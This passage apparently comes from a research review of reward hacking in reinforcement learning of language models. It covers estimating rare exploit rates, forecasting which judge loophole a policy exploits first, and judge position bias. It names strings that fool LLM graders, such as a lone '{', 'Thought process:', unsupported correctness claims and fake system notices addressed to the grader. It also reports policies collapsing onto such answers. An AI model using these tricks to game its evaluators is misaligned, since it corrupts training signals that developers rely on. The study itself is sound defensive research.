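If the feature appears in none of 4,000 samples, its rate p is below about 0.00075 with 95% confidence. At that rate, even if the judge always accepted the feature, training would reward an average of at most 0.19 responses containing it per step. Wu and colleagues give a limit of about 0.00037 when the feature is absent from 8,192 samples.

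These limits can rule out early and frequent rewards, but they can't show that a feature will stay absent. To establish that a run of 76,800 responses should contain fewer than one example, an auditor would need about 230,000 samples without a hit, three times as many as the run. The limit also assumes independent samples. If the feature appears on only a few kinds of prompt, sixteen responses to the same problem are less informative than one response to each of sixteen different problems.

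When the feature is an exact string, an auditor can calculate its probability without waiting for it to appear. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these token probabilities is the *total log-likelihood*. For a lone "{", the calculation must include the token that ends the response, or it will also count every longer response that begins with a brace.

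Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the *per-token log-likelihood*, which doesn't measure how often the policy would produce the text. For example, "{" and the end token might have a total of −9.2, or −4.6 per token. A short phrase repeated five times might have a total of −17 over 21 tokens, or only −0.8 per token, because the phrase is easy to predict after its first appearance. The phrase has the higher per-token value, but the policy would write the brace about 2,400 times as often. Lyu and colleagues found that the total worked well in place of sampled propensity for predicting exploitation, while the per-token version did not.

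Even the total covers only one wording. A policy can claim in thousands of ways that its answer is correct, so the likelihood of any one wording is only a lower limit on how likely the policy is to make the claim. Features such as length or a confident tone have no single string to score.

### Importance sampling for very rare exploits

*Importance sampling* uses a second model, the *proposal*, that shows the feature often. The auditor samples from the proposal and corrects for the difference in probability. If g(y) is the proposal's probability for response y, then

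p = average over the proposal's responses of F(y) · π_start(y)/g(y)

where F(y) is 1 if the response shows the feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes a certain exploit once in a million responses and the proposal writes it 20% of the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.000001/0.2, or 0.000005. About 20 of 100 samples will show the exploit, and their weights add up to 0.0001. Dividing by 100 recovers one in a million.

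The method is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low when the proposal favors the wrong version of the exploit. Suppose the policy uses wording A in 99% of its exploits, and the proposal almost always uses wording B. A typical batch contains only B, so the estimate is about 1% of the true value. The average is still correct because an occasional batch contains A with an enormous weight.

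Angell and colleagues built proposals by adding a vector to a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could mix the altered model's predictions with the original's at each token, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead searches for changes to the model's weights that make the rare event more common.

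Rare-event methods do not always need fewer samples than direct sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a small story-writing model. For one prompt, about a million direct samples put the probability of a toxic story at 0.0000124. They then ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.000037, compared with about 0.000029 expected from direct sampling with the same number of samples.

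Liu and colleagues' own method samples from the original model instead of a proposal. It pauses at intervals and gives more continuations to unfinished responses that look likely to end in the rare event, adjusting their weights to compensate. The best version had a standard deviation of 0.000020, so it needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Its average was within 5% of the reference, but a single run could still be off by more than the probability being estimated.

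### EleutherAI's estimates of coding exploits

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried using importance sampling to get early warning of reward hacking. It generated about 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem came with a flawed checker, a secure checker and a hint about the flaw. One flawed checker skipped all its tests if the code contained a certain comment.

They assumed that a reasoning model usually works out how to cheat before it cheats, so they looked for natural-sounding reasoning that leads to an exploit. Their method, *reasoning interpolation*, works as follows:

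1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. They call this copy the donor.
2. The donor answers the problems with reasoning. Because the fine-tuning never trained the reasoning directly, it should still resemble the original model's own.
3. They give the opening words of that reasoning to the original model, which completes the answer.
4. They count the successful exploits, weighting each by the original model's probability for the opening divided by the donor's.

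The openings were more natural. At the first checkpoint, five words from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the original model, and 4.1% of the completions were exploits. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8, and 0.5% of their completions were exploits.

The estimated rates were still far off. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on a separate set of exploits and compared the estimates with direct sampling at successive checkpoints:

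| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Later they exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. The direct rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it comes from only a few exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that can't explain a 100,000-fold gap. In a run of 76,800 responses, the direct rate implies about 22 exploits, while the estimate implies almost certainly none.

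The assumption about reasoning was wrong for early exploits. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. The model had reasoned innocently and happened to write code that passed the flawed checker. The donor's openings pointed toward deliberate cheating, so they missed the most common route to an early exploit. By checkpoint 44, only about 17% of exploits lacked such words.

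The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%, and it perfectly separated the 6 cases that did from the 10 that didn't. The log-probability of sample exploits placed directly after the prompt predicted no better than chance, so calculating the likelihood of a fixed answer may not work for models that reason before answering.

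However, the test was easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits at all. The slope mostly distinguished those models from the one that had. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so no policy had to find an exploit by sampling. EleutherAI's earlier post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reported that reinforcement learning had produced less hacking than expected, possibly because the Qwen 3 models used tended not to carry an exploit over from one problem to another. And because the donor learns from examples of known exploits, the method gives little warning of exploits missing from those examples.

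## An experiment that predicted which loophole would be exploited first

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* left open whether anyone can predict what a policy will find by sampling during reinforcement learning. To test this, Lyu and colleagues calculated an exposure for each of 14 known kinds of exploit before training, based on how likely a small policy was to produce it and each judge's false-positive rate for it. They then trained the policy and recorded which exploit took hold first.

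### The policy, the judges and the patterns

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, worked on math problems with integer answers. A judge compared each answer with a reference, and its verdict was the only reward. The judge received the last boxed answer in the response or, if there was no box, the last 1,000 characters, so a response of just "{" reached it unchanged. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were actually correct.

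Some of the 14 patterns are almost empty, such as a lone "{" or a reasoning opener like "Thought process:". Many assert that the answer is correct, sometimes in another language or with a claim of authority. Others address the grader, for instance with a fake system notice telling it to return a positive verdict. Huang and colleagues had compiled 13 of the patterns, and the reasoning openers came from Zhao and colleagues. Rule-based detectors matched a response to a pattern only if the pattern dominated the response, so an ordinary wrong attempt never counted as an exploit. The detectors flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions and agreed with human annotators' blind labels on all 150 policy outputs checked.

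Lyu and colleagues chose one string to represent each family (fresh random text in the case of gibberish) and measured its false-positive rate on 471 problems with each of seven judges. Four of these were the core judges:

- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the easiest to fool.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model.
- R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Huang and colleagues made by fine-tuning that DeepSeek model to grade answers.
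- xVerify-0.5B-I, which accepted no string on more than 0.4% of the problems.

The researchers held back the other three judges to check whether the findings carried over.

### Why the patterns had to be planted

The policy almost never produces these patterns on its own. Lyu and colleagues found them in only 19 of the 174,760 responses they sampled from it. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, their exposure at the start of training would have been about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policy went on to exploit first.

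They therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning. There was a precedent: Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that if about 1% of the fine-tuning examples show reward hacking, the behavior resurfaces in later reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the pattern strings. They split the families at random into three groups and rotated three doses among them:

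| Group | Examples | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 families) | unsupported claims that the answer is correct | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| B (5 families) | "Thought process:", fake system notices | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| C (4 families) | a lone "{", gibberish | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each percentage, or dose, is the share of fine-tuning examples given to each family in the group. The design is a Latin square, so each group receives each dose exactly once. A judge's false-positive rate for "{" is the same in all three columns, but the policy's propensity to write "{" changes, which separates the two factors. Measured propensities always followed the order of the doses.

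The problems came in two sets, hard and easy. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times.

The experiment had 36 main runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of the four core judges, two problem sets and three seeds. Nine paired the held-out judges with the hard problems, and three were controls that started from a policy fine-tuned without any planted strings. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps of 256 responses, with no KL penalty.

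Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. For each family, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of outputs that showed the pattern and were wrong but accepted by the judge. They recorded an *exploitation event* when this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value, or at least ten more of the 200 outputs, at two evaluations in a row. Measuring the rise from the starting value kept the judge's initial mistakes from counting as hacking.

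### Which pattern came first

Events occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

A ranking by false-positive rate failed when the judge's worst flaw involved a string planted at a low dose, such as "{" at 0.3%.

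These runs don't establish that the plain product is the best formula. Lyu and colleagues fitted a model that can give the logarithms of the two factors different weights. Any weight on propensity between 0.46 and 1.66 times the weight on the false-positive rate ranked the right pattern first in every run.

They also tested how well each score separates patterns that took hold from patterns that didn't, using the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 24 core runs the results were:

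| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | 0.379 |

Static accuracy is how well the judge grades ordinary right and wrong answers. The test treated a less accurate judge as more exploitable, but the result below 0.5 means that less accurate judges tended to be less exploitable.

Exposure has a real but modest lead of 0.037 over the false-positive rate, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.055. The lead is modest partly because most comparisons are easy. Only 9 of the 336 combinations of run and pattern in the core runs had an event, and the 84 combinations that involve xVerify score near zero on both measures because that judge accepts almost nothing. Propensity matters most in choosing among the flaws that a judge has, where the false-positive rate alone was right only half the time.

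Replacing the sampled propensity with the string's total log-likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.976, while using the per-token log-likelihood gave 0.543, barely better than guessing. Even the planted dose, which doesn't require measuring the policy, gave 0.971.

Two of the core judges can be compared more cleanly, because within each seed they trained the same starting policy. R1-Distill-Verifier accepts "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while its DeepSeek base model accepts them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three seeds. It exploited the base model in only one, which was also the only seed where any pattern had high exposure to that judge. R1-Distill-Verifier still graded ordinary answers more accurately, at 97.9% against 93.3%. Huang and colleagues had seen the same contrast in their own training runs.

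### When exploitation begins

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 had an event in the main runs. Above that level, higher exposure meant an earlier start. Across the 12 first events, the onset step was roughly proportional to one over exposure:

ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 · ln(exposure)

This puts onset at about step 144 for an exposure of 1.92 and step 67 for an exposure of 4.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of responses containing it have been rewarded. If so, doubling the rate of reward should halve the time it takes. The counts fit this only loosely, ranging from 234 to 804 rewarded responses before a pattern took hold. For the patterns exploited first, rewarded responses accumulated at 1.2 to 2.6 times the initial rate.

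### A worked example with two planted patterns

In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary contamination would. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more runs, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate, and they recorded their predictions before training.

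One run used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge and two ways of asserting correctness. The *authority claim* reads "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The *proof claim* says that the answer is correct and can be proven by certain theorems, which it never gives. The policy produced the authority claim in 2.13% of its responses and the proof claim in 0.59%. The judge accepted the authority claim on 61% of problems and the proof claim on 90%. With 256 responses per step, the exposures were

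authority claim: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.33

proof claim: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.35

An audit of the judge alone would have flagged the proof claim, but exposure was about 2.5 times as high for the authority claim. The timing formula predicted that the authority claim would take hold at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. It took hold at step 60.

At the initial rate, the judge would have rewarded only about 200 authority claims by then. But across the six runs, the judge rewarded the first exploited pattern 378 to 670 times before its event, because the pattern became more common while it was being rewarded.

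The other five runs also went as predicted:

| Judge | Two planted patterns, with exposures | Predicted onset (90% window) | First event | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | authority claim 3.33, proof claim 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | authority claim, 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | authority claim 3.37, proof claim 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | authority claim, 50 | proof claim, 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" 4.33, "Thought process:" 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 50 |
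| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" 4.55, "Thought process:" 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | proof claim 3.23, fake system notice 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | proof claim, 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | proof claim 3.66, fake system notice 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | proof claim, 50 | none |

In the first four rows, the pattern with the lower false-positive rate took hold first because the policy wrote it much more often. In the last two rows, the policy wrote the fake system notice more often, but the judge accepted the proof claim at three times the rate, and the proof claim took hold first. Neither the false-positive rate nor how often the policy wrote a pattern is enough to predict the result in all six rows.

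Lyu and colleagues deliberately tested only clear cases. They trained a policy only if the top exposure was at least 2.5 and also at least 1.3 times the next highest, and if exposure and the competing factor disagreed in at least 90% of resamples of the data. They abandoned an earlier pairing before training on it because the two disagreed in only 55% to 66% of resamples. The six runs therefore provide little evidence about how well exposure predicts which pattern is exploited first when exposures are nearly equal. All six events also came earlier than the center of the predicted window, which suggests that a timing formula fitted to heavily seeded policies predicts somewhat late times for lightly seeded ones.

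### Blocking one pattern

A developer who finds a loophole usually patches it. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the core runs on hard problems with a rule that rejected one pattern, and again recorded their predictions beforehand. They picked cases where exposure and the false-positive rate pointed to different patterns once the rule was in place.

In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy exploited the same pattern as before, because it had not been exploiting the blocked one. In a third run, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited under R1-Distill-Verifier, and the policy moved to the pattern with the next highest exposure. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none.

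The prediction failed for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. With the original exploit blocked, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but it never spread. The judge accepted it on 30% of problems and accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so producing the notice brought hardly any more reward than answering normally. The policy adopted the authority claim instead, which ranked third with an exposure of 2.04, just behind the proof claim at 2.15. The expected-advantage score subtracts the overall acceptance rate, which correctly moves the system notice out of first place but wrongly puts the proof claim there.

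Blocking the first pattern the policy would have exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. When a judge has several flaws the policy can reach, fixing the one it is most likely to exploit delays exploitation only briefly.

### Judges held back from the main analysis

The three held-out judges were General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Events occurred in five of their nine runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all five and the highest false-positive rate in three. The exposure level of 1.92 from the core runs correctly predicted whether an event would occur in eight of the nine runs. The exception was a General-Verifier run that reached an exposure of 2.74 without an event.

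Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate here, with an AUROC of 0.995 compared with 0.979. The difference was not statistically significant at the conventional threshold (p = 0.066).

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the simplest case because it has essentially one flaw. It accepts "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation for the seed in which "{" received the 0.3% dose, and none occurred.

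They also audited Qwen3.8-27B but did not train against it. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, and no pattern would have had an exposure above 0.17, even at the highest propensity they had measured. Zhao and colleagues found acceptance rates of 60% to 90% for the same phrase in the older and larger Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, though with different prompts and problems. The researchers required each held-out judge to accept at least one string about 10% of the time, so their choice of judges favors exploitable ones.

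### Why every event occurred on hard problems

None of the runs on easy problems had an event, though some patterns there reached exposures as high as 9.4. The 24 core runs form 12 pairs that differ only in the problem set. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple tests).

The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of pattern responses on both hard and easy problems early in training. But the exploitable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% on easy ones, where the policy usually answered correctly. An accepted exploit therefore competed with fewer other accepted responses on hard problems and received about 2.6 times the advantage it did on easy ones.

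The expected-advantage score, which accounts for these acceptance rates, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Nearly all of that gain came from the easy problems. On the hard problems alone, the two AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.988 and 0.984.

The two problem sets also differed in their mix of sources. The gap in acceptance rates persisted among problems from a single source, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on a single-source set, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

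In another kind of environment, easy tasks gave no such protection. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that earned points for following writing instructions, plus a hidden bonus for using a word such as "silver". When the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, it scored near zero on the task, and the word appeared in half of its responses by step 38. When it could improve gradually on seven instructions, the word took 77 steps to become that common. But when the task was so easy that the model scored perfectly from the start, the word still appeared in half of its responses by step 47.

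The reward rule probably explains the difference. The bonus for "silver" was added to the task score, so a response with the word always scored higher than an equally good response without it. In the mathematics runs, a correct answer and an accepted exploit both earned exactly 1, so exploiting could increase the reward only where correct answers were rare.

### Later takeovers

The policy did not always keep exploiting the first pattern it found. In four of the two-pattern runs, it first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate. In three of those four, the other planted pattern had its own event 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. These later patterns had started with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, below the 1.92 that had looked like a minimum in the main runs.

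GRPO scores each response relative to its group's average. In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. At the start it accepted about 21% of all responses, so both patterns did much better than average. "{" spread first because the policy wrote it about four times as often. As "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose toward 69%. A typical "{" response then had an advantage near zero, while "Thought process:" still had an average advantage of about 0.37. From then on, training moved probability from "{" to "Thought process:".

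Six of the main, blocked and two-pattern runs had a second event, and in all six the later pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one. But a pattern can take over only if the policy is still sampling it. In the worked example, the proof claim had a 90% false-positive rate but no longer appeared in the policy's responses, so the authority claim remained dominant.

The count of 6 in 12 therefore understates how useful an audit of the judge alone is for a long training run. Exposure at the start predicts which pattern the policy adopts first, and the judge's false-positive rate helps predict which pattern will replace it.

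### How far the result carries

The most direct test of whether propensity causes exploitation was inconclusive. In the core runs, events occurred in 0 of 112 combinations of run and pattern at the 0.3% dose, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. Events became more frequent as the dose increased, as expected, but the test gave p = 0.056. It had little power because all nine events involved only four families, and even the most favorable arrangement of those events would have given p = 0.017.

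The main runs are also not all independent, because the 33 seeded runs share three starting policies. The six two-pattern runs each had their own. If we count each starting policy once, exposure correctly predicted which loophole would be exploited first for all nine, the false-positive rate alone did so for two, and propensity alone for four.

The experiment covers one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and patterns other researchers had already published. Because the propensities were artificial, it can't show how often a natural policy would come to exploit these judges. The size of exposure's lead also depends on the doses, which differed by a factor of about 13. Natural propensities may differ by much more, or may rise and fall with the judge's preferences.

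Prime Intellect did use natural propensities, with rewards for words that the model already wrote at various rates in stories about an ancient forest. In separate runs, each rewarding a single word, the results were:

| Rewarded word | Share of responses at the start | Steps to reach half of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (48% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
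| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The order in which the patterns were exploited broadly supports the role of propensity, but the timing doesn't match the mathematics runs. With 128 responses per step and a reward for every occurrence, "Tuesday" had an exposure of only about 0.2, yet it appeared in nearly half of all responses within 100 steps. "Midnight" had an exposure of 2.0, for which the formula from the mathematics runs predicts onset around step 138. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in those runs, which may explain much of the difference. The 1.92 level is best read as the result of using one learning rate and a 300-step limit, and a pattern below it can still be exploited, but more slowly.

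Comparing training set-ups is harder still. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models learned to write code against exploitable tests, usually with a very weak KL penalty. Policies that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of their responses were hacks. The order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate all affected this timing. Hacking became dominant sooner when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues tentatively suggest that this order leaves hard problems concentrated later in training, where correct answers are too rare to compete. Exposure is therefore more reliable for ranking patterns within one run than for predicting when hacking will become common across different runs.

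High exposure doesn't always lead to growth, either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models to write Python programs, with no KL penalty, and rewarded any program that passed its task's few original tests. Programs were then checked against a larger set of tests to find false passes, which had passed the original tests but failed others. Sixteen samples per task before training predicted well where false passes would earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main model. But over 400 steps, the share of rewarded programs that were false passes rose only from 14.5% to 15.2% in that model, and it did not grow in the other two.

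Zhang points out that a correct program and a wrong program that passes the tests earn the same reward, so training on a group containing both doesn't favor the wrong one. The errors also varied, and in the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A lone "{" can fool a judge on hundreds of problems, so reinforcing it on one problem also makes the policy more likely to use it on the rest. A bug that passes the tests for a single task probably isn't reinforced across tasks in this way.

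Finally, the mathematics runs had no KL penalty. In the worked example, suppose the policy uses each claim at the same rate on every problem, so that the authority claim earns 0.61 on average and the proof claim 0.90. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would use the proof claim about five times as often as the authority claim, despite its lower propensity. With no penalty, the proof claim's higher reward should favor it even more. The actual run settled on the authority claim because the policy had stopped sampling the alternative. A penalty would slow the authority claim's spread and might give the proof claim time to catch up, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

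## Biases that go unused: position and rare phrasing

In the worked example, the policy didn't exploit the judge's preference for the proof claim because it had stopped writing that claim. It can't exploit a judge's preference for the first or second response at all, because it doesn't choose where its response appears.

### How large order effects are

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of chat answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the answer shown first half the time. The judges missed that rate by anywhere from 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B). Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating a comparison in the same order wouldn't reveal its bias. Swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on these chat answers and 17% on a harder benchmark.

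The slot a judge favors can change with the task. When GPT-4o-mini judged summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order decided 329 of its verdicts, and 273 of those favored the second slot. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favored the first slot on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from even in Norman and colleagues' audit, but on the *BayesJudge* summaries, order decided 908 of its verdicts, of which 794 favored the second slot and one favored the first.

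Position was the largest of the twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues measured in the judge Qwen3-8B. Across the judges they tested, moving the worse response to the first slot overturned between 7.9% and 52.8% of initially correct verdicts. Reward models that score one response at a time can't have this bias because their input has only one response.

### Why the slot bonus cancels

Suppose the judge compares each response in a GRPO group with the same anchor answer. Let Qᵢ be the reward that response i would earn on quality alone, and let b be the bonus for the favored slot. Then

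rᵢ = Qᵢ + b · sᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if response i was in the favored slot and 0 otherwise. If the developers always put the policy's response in the same slot, sᵢ is the same for the whole group. Subtracting the group mean then removes the bonus:

rᵢ − r̄ = Qᵢ − Q̄

If a coin flip chooses the slot for each response, the bonus doesn't cancel within a single group:

rᵢ − r̄ = (Qᵢ − Q̄) + b · (sᵢ − s̄)

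But the coin doesn't depend on the response, so the last term averages to zero over many flips. The judge's preference for a slot therefore creates no expected push toward any feature. Dividing by the group's standard deviation complicates this slightly, because the flips change it too, but the expected advantage still depends only on the quality of the responses in the group.

A KL penalty doesn't change the conclusion. A fixed slot multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, exp(b/β), which cancels after dividing by Z. No response can affect its own slot, so the policy can't get a better one through more KL divergence or more sampling.

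### The harm that remains

Assigning responses to slots at random adds noise to the reward. If quality varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the slot bonus is 0.3, random assignment adds a standard deviation of 0.15 and accounts for 69% of the variance in reward. The policy still improves on average, but it needs more samples. Judging each response in both orders and averaging the results gives every response half the bonus, which cancels within the group, but this takes twice as many judge calls.

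A fixed slot adds no noise, but when the judge can return only a win or a loss, the additive formula fails and a strong bias can hide differences in quality. Suppose the policy's response beats the anchor with probability σ(d + b), where d is its advantage in quality and b is the slot bonus. With b = 0, a response equal to the anchor in quality wins 50% of the time and one with d = 1 wins 73%. With b = 3, they win 95% and 98%, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 3. At that bonus, if all eight responses in a group are equal to the anchor in quality, there is a 68% chance that all eight win and the policy learns nothing from the group.

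Averaging the two orders only partly fixes this. At b = 3, it raises the gap between the two responses from 3 points to 5, still far below 23. Averaging can't recover much because a judge that decides almost entirely by slot provides little information about quality.

Developers mostly treat position bias as a source of bad rewards rather than as something a policy will seek out. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which concerns judges of images, warns that a judge whose accuracy collapses when the order changes gives a reward entangled with that order. Their remedies differ:

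- *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model that compares a response with a reference in both orders.
- *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order when collecting rewards. It reports that another reward model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark in one order and 29.6 in another.
- *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty to the judge's own training for verdicts that change when the responses swap places.

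### When order comes within reach

The cancellation requires the bonus to be the same for every response, which it may not be. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did. This suggests that order matters most when a judge can't identify the better response. A policy that always occupies the favored slot could then gain by writing answers that are hard to compare with the anchor. Randomizing the slots reduces this gain but doesn't remove it, because a response that would normally lose 80% of the time would win half the time if the verdict depended on slot alone.

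A response can also imitate a cue that depends on order. Zhou and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between a better first response and a worse second one, which made the second look like a considered revision. The judges then reversed between 7% and 34% of their initially correct verdicts. A policy whose answer always came second could open with the same words, and the judge would see nearly the same text.

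The clearest exception is a response that lists several candidates, such as five slogans. If the judge gives most weight to the first slogan, the bonus for putting the best one first doesn't cancel, because the order is part of the response. This order is also very easy to produce. A policy that lists two candidates at random already puts the stronger one first half the time, so training could quickly teach it to lead with its best slogan and neglect the rest. No published run appears to show a policy learning any of these three tricks.

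A judge trained by reinforcement learning can directly favor one position, because its output is a choice between the texts in the first and second slots. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of creative writing this way, rewarding it for giving the higher score to the text that people preferred. If the preferred text had always come first, the judge could have earned full reward by always favoring the first slot. They included each pair in both orders, which limits that strategy to 50% accuracy. They also gave more weight to correct verdicts for whichever slot the judge was favoring less in the current batch.

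Their writing policy could not do this. For each prompt, they picked one of the policy's responses at random as a temporary reference and compared the whole group with it. A response received a reward of 1 if the judge scored it above the reference in every round of voting and −1 otherwise.

### Near-empty answers that judges accept

A policy can write any phrase, so it is mathematically possible for it to exploit a judge's bias toward rare wording. Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", on five sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted the near-empty answer. The first two columns of percentages are for MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems.

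| Judge | Blank space, MATH | "Thought process:", MATH | Average, all strings and sets | Highest, any string and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 92.4 | 88.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 70.0 | 87.8 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.8 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7 | 23.8 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 66.8 | 55.2 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
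| OpenAI o1 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A judge's average error rate across different responses can hide a severe flaw on one of them. General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, accepted a blank space as the answer to two thirds of the MATH problems, but accepted "Solution" for only 0.6% of them.

Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, the acceptance rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%, which supports this explanation. Asking judges to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote of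 five, had mixed effects, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average acceptance rate on grade-school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%.

These large rates can cause harm even if policies almost never answer a problem with two words. Zhao and colleagues found the flaw because a policy had given such answers in training.

### The policy that collapsed onto "Thought Process:"

The policy, a pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model, was trained on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. It wrote four responses to each question and was updated with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes rewarded responses more likely. During training, the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these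 empty answers correct.

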